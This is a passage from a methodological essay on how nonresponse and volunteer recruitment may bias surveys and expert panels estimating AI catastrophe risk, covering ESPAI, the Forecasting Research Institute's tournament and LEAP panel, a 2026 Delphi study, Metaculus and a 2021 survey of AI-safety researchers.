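AI Impacts concludes from the last row that a survey without this imbalance would find AI riskier. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The paper gives the response rate for people in Asia but the risk estimates for people who took their first degree there, and the two groups only partly overlap. A researcher who graduated in Beijing and now works in California may belong to the second group but not the first. The medians also differ only on the questions about extinction. On the long-run question, the median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in every region.

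Seniority could matter more when measured by years of experience, because respondents with at least twenty years in their field were less worried than the rest. The paper does not report their response rate. Suppose they make up 10% of the list but respond half as often as the average author. Correcting for this would lower the share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance from 57.8% to about 57.3%.

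### What weighting can correct

Pollsters usually deal with such imbalances by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches known population shares. Suppose women are 10% of authors and respond at 66% of the average rate, so that they make up 6.6% of respondents. Each woman's answer then counts as 10 ÷ 6.6, or about 1.5 answers, and each man's as slightly less than one. If 30% of the women and 40% of the men are concerned, weighting lowers the overall share who are concerned from 39.3% to 39.0%.

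In general, the change from weighting a single group is

change = (group's share of the population − its share of respondents) × (group's result − everyone else's result)

Here weighting changes the estimate by (0.10 − 0.066) × (30 − 40) = −0.34 points. The change is small because women are a small part of the population, and weighting matters only when both differences in brackets are large.

Industry researchers are a bigger group, so weighting for them could change the total more. If they make up 30% of nonrespondents, they are about 18% of respondents and 28% of everyone contacted. If they are also 10 points less concerned than academics, weighting would lower the total by about 1 point. If people in Asia are 40% of authors and 10 points more concerned than everyone else, weighting would raise it by about 0.6 points. Together, the three corrections would lower reported concern by less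 than a point. These population shares and differences in opinion are invented, but they would have to be far from the true values for weighting to change ESPAI's results much.

The bias may be large even though the correction is small. Weighting counts the women who answered more heavily to make up for those who did not, so it works only if both groups hold the same views on average. Suppose that, in a survey of authors, concerned people are twice as likely to answer as unconcerned people of the same sex, and women are half as likely to answer as men with the same opinion. Weighting by sex would correct the share of women but would still overstate the share of authors who are concerned.

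| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Concerned | 2,700 (30%) | 200 (20%) |
| Concerned people who answer | 540 | 20 |
| Unconcerned people who answer | 630 | 40 |
| Share of respondents who are concerned | 46% | 33% |

The true share of concerned authors is 29%, but the survey estimate is 45.5%, an error of more than 16 points. Weighting by sex lowers the estimate to 44.9%, which removes only about half a point of the error. The rest remains because, among both women and men, those who answered are more concerned than those who did not.

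A comparison of demographics would probably not even show that the sample was biased. Suppose that 40% of authors in Asia and 30% of authors elsewhere are concerned, and that in both places 20% of concerned authors and 10% of the others answer the survey. The response rate is then 14% in Asia and 13% elsewhere. Samples of 369 and 589 people are much too small to detect that difference, although the survey would overstate concern by about 17 points. Grace and colleagues write that they found no evidence of strong participation bias, but their demographic comparison could hardly have revealed bias caused by opinions.

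The 2023 survey included an experiment that could have shown whether opinions affected who responded. Before inviting most authors, the organisers offered $50 to a random 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers then offered the money to everyone. If worried authors answer because they care about the topic and others need a payment, the unpaid respondents should have been more worried than the paid ones. Grace and colleagues do not report that comparison. The test would have been weak anyway, because each group had only about 1,000 people. If 15% of one group and 8% of the other responded, the margin of error on the difference between their answers would be about 13 percentage points.

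### Respondents who had barely thought about the subject

AI Impacts has a better argument, based on what respondents reported about themselves. The survey asked how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who chose one of the lowest two of the five answers had at most talked about the subject a few times. Their median answer to the extinction questions was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. AI Impacts reasons that someone who has barely thought about a topic is unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because of it. If so, enthusiasts cannot be the reason the median is as high as 5%, since it is the same without them.

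In its defence, AI Impacts also cites the 10.3% of respondents who called the subject a particular interest, but that figure counts only those who chose the top answer, "a great deal" of thought. The next answer down, "a lot", was for people who had thought enough to have their own views. According to the paper's appendix, 1,113 respondents, at least 40% of the sample, chose one of these two answers, and 621 chose one of the lowest two. Nobody knows whether people with their own views were also a large part of the list, because a researcher's web page rarely shows how much she has thought about superhuman machines.

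Even if engaged authors were overrepresented, the effect would be small as long as their views were close to everyone else's. Suppose they are 25% of the list but 40% of respondents because they are twice as likely to answer. If 45% of them and 33% of the others give extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, the survey result would be 38%, compared with a true share of about 36%.

The paper's figures are inconsistent on how close the views were. On the extinction questions, the median was 9% among engaged respondents and 5% among those who had thought little. On the long-run question, both groups had a median of 5%. But in an appendix table, 71% of engaged respondents gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. This contradicts the engaged group's reported median, because it would put that median above 10%.

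The 71% is probably the mistake. It would mean that about 790 engaged respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 10% or more, and the 34% adds about 210 more. Only about 1,030 respondents gave 10% or more in total. That would leave fewer than 30 among the roughly 900 who had given the subject a moderate amount of thought, which is hard to believe. The published data are still worth checking, because the answer affects the defence. If 71% is right and engaged authors were twice as likely to respond, the true share who gave at least 10% would be about 30% instead of 38%.

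A more basic objection is that the respondents who had thought little about the subject were self-selected too, since most authors like them presumably ignored the invitation. Suppose that 1,000 authors have barely thought about the subject, and that 450 of them would put the chance of extinction at 5% or more. If 20% of those 450 and 14% of the other 550 respond, the survey receives 90 answers of 5% or more and 77 lower ones. The median response is then at least 5%, although most of the 1,000 would have given a lower figure.

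Opinions could affect response even among researchers who have hardly considered the subject, though the reason is less obvious because they are not campaigners and the invitation did not mention risk. Some of them have hardly considered it because they think it is silly, and they may also think that a survey about the future of AI is a waste of time. AI Impacts relies on this group, and leaving out the enthusiasts does not correct for members who decline for this reason.

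Equal medians are also weak evidence that two groups gave similar answers. So many answers are probably exactly 5% that the groups could differ a good deal and still have the same median. Comparing the proportion in each group who answered 10% or more would be a more sensitive test.

The defence rebuts the charge that activists produced the result. Hundreds of people with little interest in the subject gave a median of 5%, which is hard to explain unless many ordinary AI researchers give that kind of number when asked. But dismissive people could still have stayed away often enough to produce a response ratio of 1.3 or 1.5.

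Another answer supports the same conclusion. Of 671 respondents asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstanding AI research, about 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A sample full of campaigners would not have produced that result, although one that leaned moderately towards worry still could have.

### The argument over the 15% response rate

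Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum argued about these problems in the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a post that presented the 2023 results in pictures. One commenter, though sympathetic to concerns about AI, did not think the survey should change anyone's mind about what AI researchers believe. The commenter mainly argued that many researchers seem unconcerned, and that these researchers may never have opened the survey and would have answered it differently. The commenter added that a 15% response rate looks poor beside the 26% median in Hamilton's analysis of online surveys, especially as few large surveys pay participants so well.

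The same commenter noted that some medical journals do not publish surveys with response rates below about 60%. That standard would exclude ESPAI 2022 and 2023, the UCL survey and the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which all fall far short of it, with response rates no higher than about 20%. It would be a crude filter, though, because response rates predict bias poorly.

A second commenter asked in reply how large the bias was supposed to be. If concerned researchers were three times as likely to answer, the 40% of respondents who gave extinction at least a 10% chance would correspond to about 20% of researchers. This commenter found a ratio of 3, or even 2, implausible for an invitation that mentioned only progress in AI. A researcher's decision to answer depends on her workload, her spam filter, her need for $50 and dozens of other things. These cannot all have large effects, so a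 large effect from an opinion only indirectly linked to the invitation would be surprising.

The second commenter then suggested a ratio of about 1.5, because the largest demographic differences in response were about that size. At that ratio, the 40% might really be 30% or 50%. Demographic differences are a reasonable starting point when nothing better is available, but differences by opinion could be larger. Worried people's interest in the topic could have a larger effect on whether they respond than their job or sex does, or almost no effect.

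The commenter seems not to have noticed that a ratio of 1.5 is above the break-even ratio for the median, which is about 1.37. If the bias runs towards concern, a ratio of 1.5 would put the typical AI author's estimate below 5%. The defenders can reasonably say that a substantial minority of AI researchers sees a serious risk, but their own estimate of the bias is too large to support the better-known claim about the median.

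Grace, who also replied to the critic, asked where the picture of unconcerned researchers came from. The second commenter agreed that many AI researchers are extremely sceptical about the risk, but thought the survey broadly matched academic opinion. The critic's picture came partly from conversations with two computer science professors, one of whom had said that the results did not match the level of concern among friends and colleagues. Conversations with friends are also a self-selected sample, and a much smaller one, and people may not voice worries about extinction at work. Still, a biased survey is one possible explanation for the mismatch.

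The critic proposed sending the survey to 4,000 randomly chosen authors and paying each respondent $100. If 30% answered, the payments would total $120,000, less than the roughly $139,000 needed to pay 2,778 respondents $50 each. Having 1,200 answers instead of 2,778 would raise the ordinary margin of error only from about 2 points to about 3. The proposal depends on the extra money doubling the response rate. Grace answered that the team had tried $100 the year before and that it had, if anything, lowered the response rate. The critic found this hard to believe, and Grace gave no figures.

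### A 2019 survey of similar authors

Another way to look for bias is to compare different teams' surveys of similar people. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey of ICML and NeurIPS authors had a 20% response rate. Its median respondent gave extremely bad long-run outcomes a 2% chance, compared with 5% in the ESPAI rounds of 2016, 2022 and 2023.

The gap may mean that ESPAI attracts more worried people, but there are other possible explanations. Grace notes that the two teams asked similar but not identical questions. Opinions may also have changed between the surveys, although concern would have had to fall after 2016 and then return to its old level by 2022. A real change fits better for extremely *good* outcomes, where the median was 20% in both 2016 and 2019, and 10% in 2022.

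The gap between 2% and 5% may also be smaller than it sounds. In ESPAI 2023, 42% of respondents put the probability of extremely bad outcomes below 5%. If that share had been 8 or 9 percentage points higher, at just over half, the median would have dropped below 5%, perhaps to 2%, which could account for the whole gap. Different wording, different respondents or both could easily produce a difference of that size.

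The two series do agree on how many researchers want AI safety to have a higher priority, but their questions defined safety differently. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a report by Zhang and colleagues on the same survey, found that 68% of respondents wanted the field to give safety a higher priority. ESPAI reported 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Zhang and colleagues defined safety broadly, as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. One of ESPAI's examples was research on long-term existential risks. The agreement is therefore weaker than the figures suggest, because a researcher who wants more reliable software could say yes to Zhang and colleagues' question without fearing extinction.

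The surveys are also not fully independent. Zhang and her colleague Allan Dafoe had worked with Grace on the 2016 round of ESPAI. More importantly, both series recruited authors by invitation, and most of those invited did not answer. If dismissive researchers ignore every survey about the future of AI, all the surveys will miss them, and the results can agree but be wrong in the same direction. Agreement is good evidence against a bias peculiar to one team's name or invitation, but little evidence against a bias that both share.

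### ESPAI 2024

The next round of ESPAI was smaller. AI Impacts reports 1,580 respondents for 2024, but its announcement gives neither the number of people invited nor the response rate. According to the FAQ, tens of thousands of people were sent a link for explaining why they were not taking part. If that means at least 20,000, the respondents are at most about 8% of those invited, roughly half the rate of 2023.

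This estimate could be wrong if AI Impacts counted respondents differently in the two years or used the phrase loosely. A search found no comparison of the 2024 respondents with nonrespondents beyond the few replies to that link, though AI Impacts may have made one.

If the response rate did halve, the change in concern since 2023 would be harder to interpret, because the response ratio may have changed too. The 2024 estimate itself would not necessarily be less accurate than the earlier one. Comparing respondents with nonrespondents on gender, region and employer, as was done for 2023, would probably not reveal a change in the response ratio, but the lower response rate would at least give readers a reason to be careful with the trend.

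### The survey reported in November 2026

More than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems), according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, an article published on the news site Digital Journal on 7 November (Sandle, 2026).

Judging by the dates, subject and figures, the survey is probably the Cybernews poll of 103 authors of AI papers. Cybernews ran the poll online from 1 to 9 October 2026, a month before the article, and also asked about systems that improve themselves. According to Playtech, almost 40% of the respondents wanted to slow down the most advanced systems. The two reports match if at least another 10% or so wanted to stop. If they describe the same survey, treating them as separate surveys would count the same evidence twice.

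It is unclear how Cybernews found the 103 respondents or how many people it invited. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate a response rate or tell whether the respondents are closer to a random sample of authors or to a group of volunteers.

Few respondents seem to have skipped questions. The percentages Playtech reports fit 102 or 103 answers, so at most about one person skipped each of these questions. Any serious bias would therefore have arisen before people started the survey.

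Even a perfect random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. "More than half" could mean as few as 52 people, which would be consistent with a true share of 45%, so the poll cannot show that a majority of AI researchers want to slow down or stop.

The result is still higher than the most comparable figure from ESPAI 2023. That survey asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a somewhat or much slower rate, while 39% chose a faster one. Researchers may have become more cautious in the three years between the surveys, but the questions also differed. ESPAI asked about the speed of AI progress in general and did not offer stopping as an answer.

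About 64% of the Cybernews respondents found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, yet more expected AI to have a good long-term effect on humanity (48.5%) than a bad one (29%). In ESPAI 2023, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. The lower optimism in 2026 could reflect the news, the wording or the people who chose to take part. These explanations can't be separated because there is no information about the people who didn't take part.

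## Volunteer panels and recruitment through forecasting and rationalist networks

Several often-quoted estimates of AI risk come from volunteers rather than a sample drawn from a list. The organisers posted advertisements, asked acquaintances to take part and suggest others, or opened a website to anyone who wanted to join. Many of the volunteers belong to overlapping communities of effective altruists, hobby forecasters and rationalists. Rationalists are a loose group that formed around blogs about clear reasoning, and many of them were discussing extinction from AI years before newspapers covered it.

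### How referral gathers like-minded people

Suppose that 30% of scientists are concerned about an AI catastrophe, and that 80% of a concerned scientist's professional contacts are also concerned. If everyone has the same number of contacts, about 91% of an unconcerned scientist's contacts must be unconcerned. A survey team invites a few scientists, and each of them passes the invitation to one randomly chosen contact, who does the same. The table shows the share of people joining in each round who are concerned.

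| Round | First recruits all concerned | First recruits chosen at random | First recruits all unconcerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 9% |
| 2 | 66% | 30% | 15% |
| 3 | 56% | 30% | 19% |
| 4 | 48% | 30% | 22% |

In this example, referral preserves much of the bias in the choice of first recruits but adds none of its own. A survey that starts at an institute for the study of extinction still overstates concern after four rounds, and one that starts in a department where everyone dismisses the risk still understates concern. If concerned people are also more likely to forward invitations, the sample will drift towards concern even when the first recruits are chosen at random.

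Recruiting from a shared community can have the same effect even if nobody forwards the invitation. A notice on a forum reaches only that forum's readers, who have usually read the same arguments and follow the same writers.

Calculating a response rate requires knowing how many eligible people received an invitation. If 500 people answer a notice on Twitter, nobody knows whether 2,000 or 200,000 people saw it. A valid margin of error requires knowing each person's chance of selection, which is also unknown. Software can still calculate a margin of error, but the result doesn't account for differences between the participants and scientists in general. Meng's work on large self-selected samples suggests that these differences are usually the larger source of error.

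People who know each other also tend to give similar answers, so each extra friend adds less information than a stranger would. If participants come in groups of *m* acquaintances whose answers have a correlation of *c*, the variance of the average is larger than in a random sample by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × c

With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so 272 participants provide about as much information as 74 independent ones. This correction accounts only for chance variation. If everyone came from one side of the argument, the average would be wrong however many groups took part.

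### Choosing people for their opinions, expertise or forecasting record

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting, has run one project that chose people purely for their opinions. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, FRI's research director, said the concerned group put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. If these were the groups' averages, the average for all 22 people would be about 12.6%. With 16 concerned people and 6 sceptics, it would have been about 18%. The overall average depends on how many people the organisers chose from each side, so it doesn't measure what people in general believe. FRI wanted to learn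 why the two sides disagreed, and equal groups were a sensible choice for that.

In principle, organisers can select people for expertise without selecting for opinion, since they can judge expertise from publications and jobs. But a panel of specialists in AI risk will lean towards concern even if the organisers never ask what applicants believe, because few people who think extinction from AI is absurd spend years studying it.

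Superforecasters qualify by making accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics. Doing so shows skill with probabilities but requires no scientific training. This way of selecting forecasters may also favour people who expect little to change, because dramatic events usually don't happen within the period a tournament covers. That tendency could make superforecasters better judges of AI risk or leave them unprepared for something new.

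### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

FRI combined experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The experts were meant to supply knowledge and the superforecasters skill at prediction, with prizes to encourage them to reach good estimates together, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary published on Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists.

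The organisers looked for experts by contacting groups that work on existential risk, university departments and company laboratories. They also asked their professional contacts to forward the invitation, and advertised through blogs, Twitter and the Effective Altruism Forum. The forum notice welcomed people who had studied existential risk formally or informally, and included an endorsement from William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism. Participants received between $2,000 and $10,000 and had to give at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks, so someone who dismissed the subject would have had to spend at least 36 hours on it.

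About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The organisers offered places to those with the most expertise. They chose 80 experts: 32 on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks, 9 on climate and 15 "general" experts who studied long-run risks to humanity. The other 89 participants were superforecasters. Philip Tetlock, one of the organisers, had helped run the research project that made superforecasters famous, so the team was partly recruiting from a community its own members had built.

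About 42% of the experts (roughly 34 people) said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters (about 8 people). In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Attending a meetup is a loose measure of commitment to effective altruism, since a sceptic may go once out of curiosity and a committed effective altruist may never go. Still, it is hard to believe that 42% of all AI, nuclear, climate and biological researchers had attended one.

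Karger of FRI called the experts a "convenience sample" and said the organisers were not claiming to have forecasts from a random set of experts. The organisers also expected their biorisk experts to be more worried than, for example, people at a global health security conference.

Experts dropped out at a much higher rate than superforecasters. On questions about pathogens asked before and after the main tournament, the number of superforecasters who answered fell from 89 to 73, a loss of 18%, while the number of biorisk experts fell from 14 to 7, a loss of 50%. Only 12 biorisk experts were originally selected, so FRI seems to have used a slightly wider definition here. Karger thought dropout was a big problem for measuring changes of mind but was less worried about its effect on the overall estimates.

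Dropout could also bias the estimates for groups this small, because FRI's main results are medians from the final stage. If the seven biorisk experts who left had been the seven least concerned, the median of those who stayed would be the eleventh-lowest of the original 14 answers, while the median of all 14 lies between the seventh and the eighth. Nobody has shown that the least concerned left, and the bias could equally run the other way.

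The tournament's report gives these medians for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | People selected | Median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 89 | 0.38% |
| Experts on nuclear, biological and climate risks | 33 | 2% |
| AI experts | 32 | 3% |
| General existential-risk experts | 15 | 4.75% |

The AI experts' median is nearly eight times the superforecasters'. Both groups answered the same questions on the same platform in the same months, so wording and timing cannot explain the gap. The groups were made up of different people, and neither was a random sample. The highest figure comes from people who study existential risk, which would be expected if people choose that work because they are worried. But there were only 15 of them, and even if FRI had drawn them at random, the true median could plausibly have been anywhere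 between the fourth-lowest and the fourth-highest of their answers.

The superforecasters' result shows that recruiting through forecasting circles does not always inflate concern, contrary to a common assumption. Their median is about a thirteenth of the 5% that AI authors gave in ESPAI 2023, although the comparison is rough because ESPAI's long-run question had no deadline and also covered outcomes as bad as extinction. A newspaper could have used this tournament to report either that forecasters think extinction from AI is very unlikely or that experts think it is a serious danger.

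The experts who feared AI may also have been more pessimistic in general. Karger says that participants who gave high estimates for one threat tended to give high estimates for the others, including nuclear war and engineered diseases. On average, the experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6%, compared with 1% for the superforecasters. Recruiting through organisations that work on existential risk could therefore select people who are generally pessimistic, whatever they know about AI. Their pessimism may also come from having studied the threats.

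Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They also found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. People who work where a view is common can easily overestimate its popularity elsewhere, and an organiser from the same community could make this mistake when judging whether a sample is typical.

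Short-run accuracy has not settled the dispute either. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well overall on 38 short-run questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The institute's companion article, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. Simple rules also did well, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The results so far therefore give no reason to prefer either estimate, 0.38% or 3%.

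The best defence of the tournament is that FRI wanted good forecasts and the reasoning behind them. Compared with people who have argued about extinction for months, chemists who spend 15 minutes on a questionnaire can provide better evidence of what chemists believe, but probably worse evidence of how likely extinction is. FRI also set money aside for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030. Forecasts about 2100 cannot be checked in time to pay participants, so for those questions FRI rewarded them for predicting what the superforecasters and experts would say, and separately asked for their own estimates. The main results use those personal estimates, which were not rewarded.

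The tournament supports the claim that well-informed people who have heard each other's arguments can still disagree about the probability of extinction by a factor of eight. It also shows that some AI specialists take the risk seriously after long discussion with sceptics. It cannot show what share of AI researchers, let alone of scientists, agree with them.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

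FRI's next large project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has asked the same people for forecasts every month since June 2025, and FRI plans to continue it until 2028. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a "carefully chosen panel of 339 experts". FRI looked for prominent people: highly cited AI scientists, well-known economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and influential policy researchers.

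Of the 76 computer scientists, 41 are professors, and 30 of those work at top-20 institutions. Of the 68 economists, 54 are professors. Twenty of the 76 people from industry work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The 119 policy researchers come from groups as different as GovAI, which concentrates on advanced AI, and AI Now, which is better known for work on present harms and the power of technology companies. This variety makes LEAP less likely than the tournament to reflect one community, although FRI still selects the members using its own judgement.

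FRI's introduction to the panel describes the members' jobs and institutions, but not how many people FRI approached, what share accepted or how much it pays them. Participation after joining is easier to estimate. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists how many people in each group answered the survey that ran from 18 August to 15 September. The table compares those numbers with the size of the panel that FRI announced two months later. The percentages are approximate because the membership may have changed in between.

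| Group | Panel members | Answered Wave 2 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 63 | 83% |
| Industry | 76 | 57 | 75% |
| Economists | 68 | 60 | 88% |
| Policy researchers | 119 | 97 | 82% |
| All experts | 339 | 277 | 82% |
| Superforecasters | 60 | 58 | 97% |
| General public | 1,400 | 1,022 | 73% |

Of the people who had already agreed to join LEAP, 82% answered Wave 2. This is not a response rate like ESPAI's 15%, so it does not show that LEAP is far more reliable. If 30% of the experts FRI approached had joined, the share who answered Wave 2 would be 0.30 × 0.82, or about 25%. Even that figure would cover only experts FRI had picked for their prominence.

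Some members skip a month and return, but others leave for good. This loss, called panel attrition, can create a false trend. Suppose a panel starts with 120 concerned members (40%) and 180 unconcerned ones. A year later, 12 of the concerned and 54 of the unconcerned have left. That leaves 108 concerned members and 126 unconcerned ones, so the concerned share has risen to 46% even though nobody has changed their mind.

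Comparing only the members who answered both times removes this false trend, because 46% of the same 234 people were concerned at the start as well. It does not show how the views of those who left have changed. This matters more now that the Forecasting Research Institute has begun to repeat questions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the eighth wave, the first to repeat a question from the first wave.

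FRI found little difference between the four kinds of expert. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups were statistically significant at the 5% level, which FRI considers similar to what chance would produce (about 20). This weakens the idea that AI company employees and economists expect very different futures. However, two groups of 60 people would have to differ by about 18 percentage points on a yes-or-no question for the difference to be significant. FRI may also have recruited economists who follow AI closely, in which case their agreement with computer scientists would be weak evidence of what other economists think.

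The public sample has a similar problem. FRI weighted it to match the US population, but most of its members were especially engaged participants in earlier research.

In one question about the pace of AI, LEAP asked members to predict how other members would vote. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. FRI first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress but corrected the wording after readers objected. The original wording was wrong because someone can be 90% sure that only a quarter of a panel will vote for something. The answer also depends on who belongs to the panel, so it would be difficult to apply to scientists in general even if every member predicted the vote perfectly.

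LEAP's first three waves focused on AI progress and its effects on science, work and daily life. FRI mostly studies catastrophic risk in separate projects with specialists, though it planned to add some questions about risk to LEAP. The panel's general forecasts are a poor substitute for such questions. The median expert expected AI to matter as much by 2040 as electricity or the car, but someone who expects that could be optimistic, worried or undecided about catastrophe.

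LEAP is useful because it records what an identifiable group of leading experts predicted, and why, before anyone knows the outcome. A random sample of scientists would include few such experts. The panel can show that these experts disagree with the head of an AI company about the next five years, or that members who stayed on the panel have changed their minds. Using it to estimate how many AI researchers hold a view requires assuming that prominent researchers who agree to monthly surveys think like the rest of the field.

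### The 2026 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, run in three rounds between September and November 2025. A Delphi study asks experts the same questions several times and shows them the group's answers between rounds so they can reconsider. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance or AI risks.

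The team recruited participants by writing to people in a database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals, asking participants to nominate colleagues, publishing a form on which experts could nominate themselves, and approaching people through professional networks. Of the 826 people invited through the database and colleagues' nominations, 163 (20%) took part. The other 109 participants, 40% of the panel, presumably came through the public form and professional networks, for which there is no count of invitations. The 20% participation rate therefore covers only part of the panel, and the study as a whole has no response rate.

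Of the 272 participants, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. Someone who disagrees with most of the group may tire of reading the others' reasons and leave, which would make the panel look more united than it was. People may also leave because they are busy, regardless of their views. The account of recruitment mentions no payment, but the paper lists many participants as co-authors. If they knew beforehand that they would be listed, co-authorship may have appealed most to people who wanted AI risks taken seriously.

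The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years under existing practices. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A financial crash could meet that definition without threatening anyone's survival, so these figures are not estimates of extinction risk and are not comparable with ESPAI's 5%.

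The average estimate for the danger from AI systems with capabilities such as deception or weapons design was 21.5%, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. Saeri and colleagues calculated the interval by bootstrapping, or drawing many new samples from the participants' answers and measuring how much the average varies. If everyone who nominated themselves was unusually worried, every new sample would contain only answers from unusually worried people. The interval therefore describes variation among people like the participants, and scientists' true average could lie far outside it.

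Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that self-nominated experts may be more concerned than others, and that people may be especially concerned about their own specialities. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. An expert on AI systems that pursue the wrong goals may have entered that field because she expected a disaster.

The result for excessive reliance on AI runs against that explanation. People who knew about this risk ranked it only 20th of the 24 for severity, but it came eighth when the whole panel chose its three main concerns. These specialists do not seem to have exaggerated their own subject, although severity and concern are different measures.

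Comparing the 163 people from the counted invitations with the other 109 would be a better test of self-nomination. If the self-nominated experts gave much higher estimates for the same risks, how they joined the panel would be a likely reason. Similar estimates would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the first group also included people whom participants had nominated. The team has published its data, so outsiders could make this comparison if the files record how each person joined.

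The team had good reason to use specialists, because a randomly chosen physicist would usually lack the knowledge to rank 24 kinds of risk and might reasonably leave most of the questionnaire blank. If self-selection raised every estimate by a similar amount, the order of the risks could still be right even though the estimates were too high. The study is therefore better evidence of which dangers people in AI governance and safety would tackle first than of how many experts expect a catastrophe. Its participants would be a tiny and unusual part of any sample of scientists.

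### Metaculus as a volunteer crowd

Metaculus is a forecasting website where anyone with an account can enter a probability. The site combines the entries into a community forecast and scores people once the answer is known. Members choose which questions to answer rather than being sampled for each one, so the people who answer a question about extinction may differ from those who answer one about an election.

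Membership does not depend on a person's job, so a thousand members could include hundreds of scientists or almost none. People who think about AI every day are also more likely to find a question about AI and return to update their answers, much as people interested in AI risk were more likely to attend the Harvard talk.

Scoring could push extinction forecasts down. Members can only receive a score if humanity survives, and in that case an answer of 0% scores better than an answer of 5%. A member who cares mainly about points therefore has a reason to enter a number below her real estimate. Many members presumably enter what they believe anyway, so it is unclear whether this incentive outweighs any tendency of worried people to answer more often.

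Metaculus does not claim to represent scientists. Its members can revise their forecasts whenever news arrives, and anyone can compare the site's past forecasts with what happened, which makes it useful for getting a probability quickly. It provides no evidence of what biologists or physicists think, because it does not separate their answers from everyone else's.

### A survey of people who work on AI risk

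In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed people working on long-term risks from AI. He sent two questions to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives shared them within OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, Open Philanthropy and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Of about 117 recipients, 44 (38%) replied.

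That is more than twice ESPAI 2023's response rate, but the survey is much weaker evidence about scientists' views because nearly everyone on its list had chosen to work on AI risk. The figure of 117 is also approximate. At OpenAI, a colleague posted the survey in a chat channel with 85 members, asked only those who fitted the description to answer, and then estimated how many members fitted it.

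In one question, respondents estimated how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%. This outcome includes futures in which humanity survives but loses most of its potential, so the figures are not estimates of extinction risk.

The median answer was 70% among the five respondents who gave MIRI as their affiliation and 26% among those who named another organisation. Bensinger checked whether his MIRI colleagues had been more willing to answer. They made up about 15% of the people who received the survey and 19% of the respondents who named an employer, a small difference that could easily be due to chance. But 17 of the 44 respondents named no employer, so the check is incomplete.

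An earlier survey of the same small field, from August 2020, had 75 respondents, whose median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI was 10%. Only one of the 43 who named an employer worked at MIRI. That cannot explain the whole gap with Bensinger's survey, where the median was still 26% among people from other named organisations. The 2020 survey also approached more organisations, used a different definition and offered a list of possible answers, 14 of them below 10%. The estimate of what AI safety researchers think differs threefold depending on which survey a reader sees.

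The best argument for Bensinger's survey is that he wanted to find out how much people in this field disagreed. He had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations would give more than a 10% chance that too little technical safety research would ruin much of the future's value. Only 11 of the 19 respondents he counted for this purpose (58%) did. One respondent gave about 2% on both of the survey's questions, and another gave more than 95%. The survey shows that not everyone in AI safety in 2021 thought disaster was nearly certain. It gives no information about AI researchers who had chosen to work on something else.

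## Drawing a random sample of scientists in each discipline

The surveys described so far either invited AI researchers or relied on volunteers. To find out what scientists in general think about an AI catastrophe, a survey team would have to pick scientists at random from chemistry, biology and other disciplines. Other teams have already sampled scientists this way to ask about religion, publishing and careers.

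### Fixing the population

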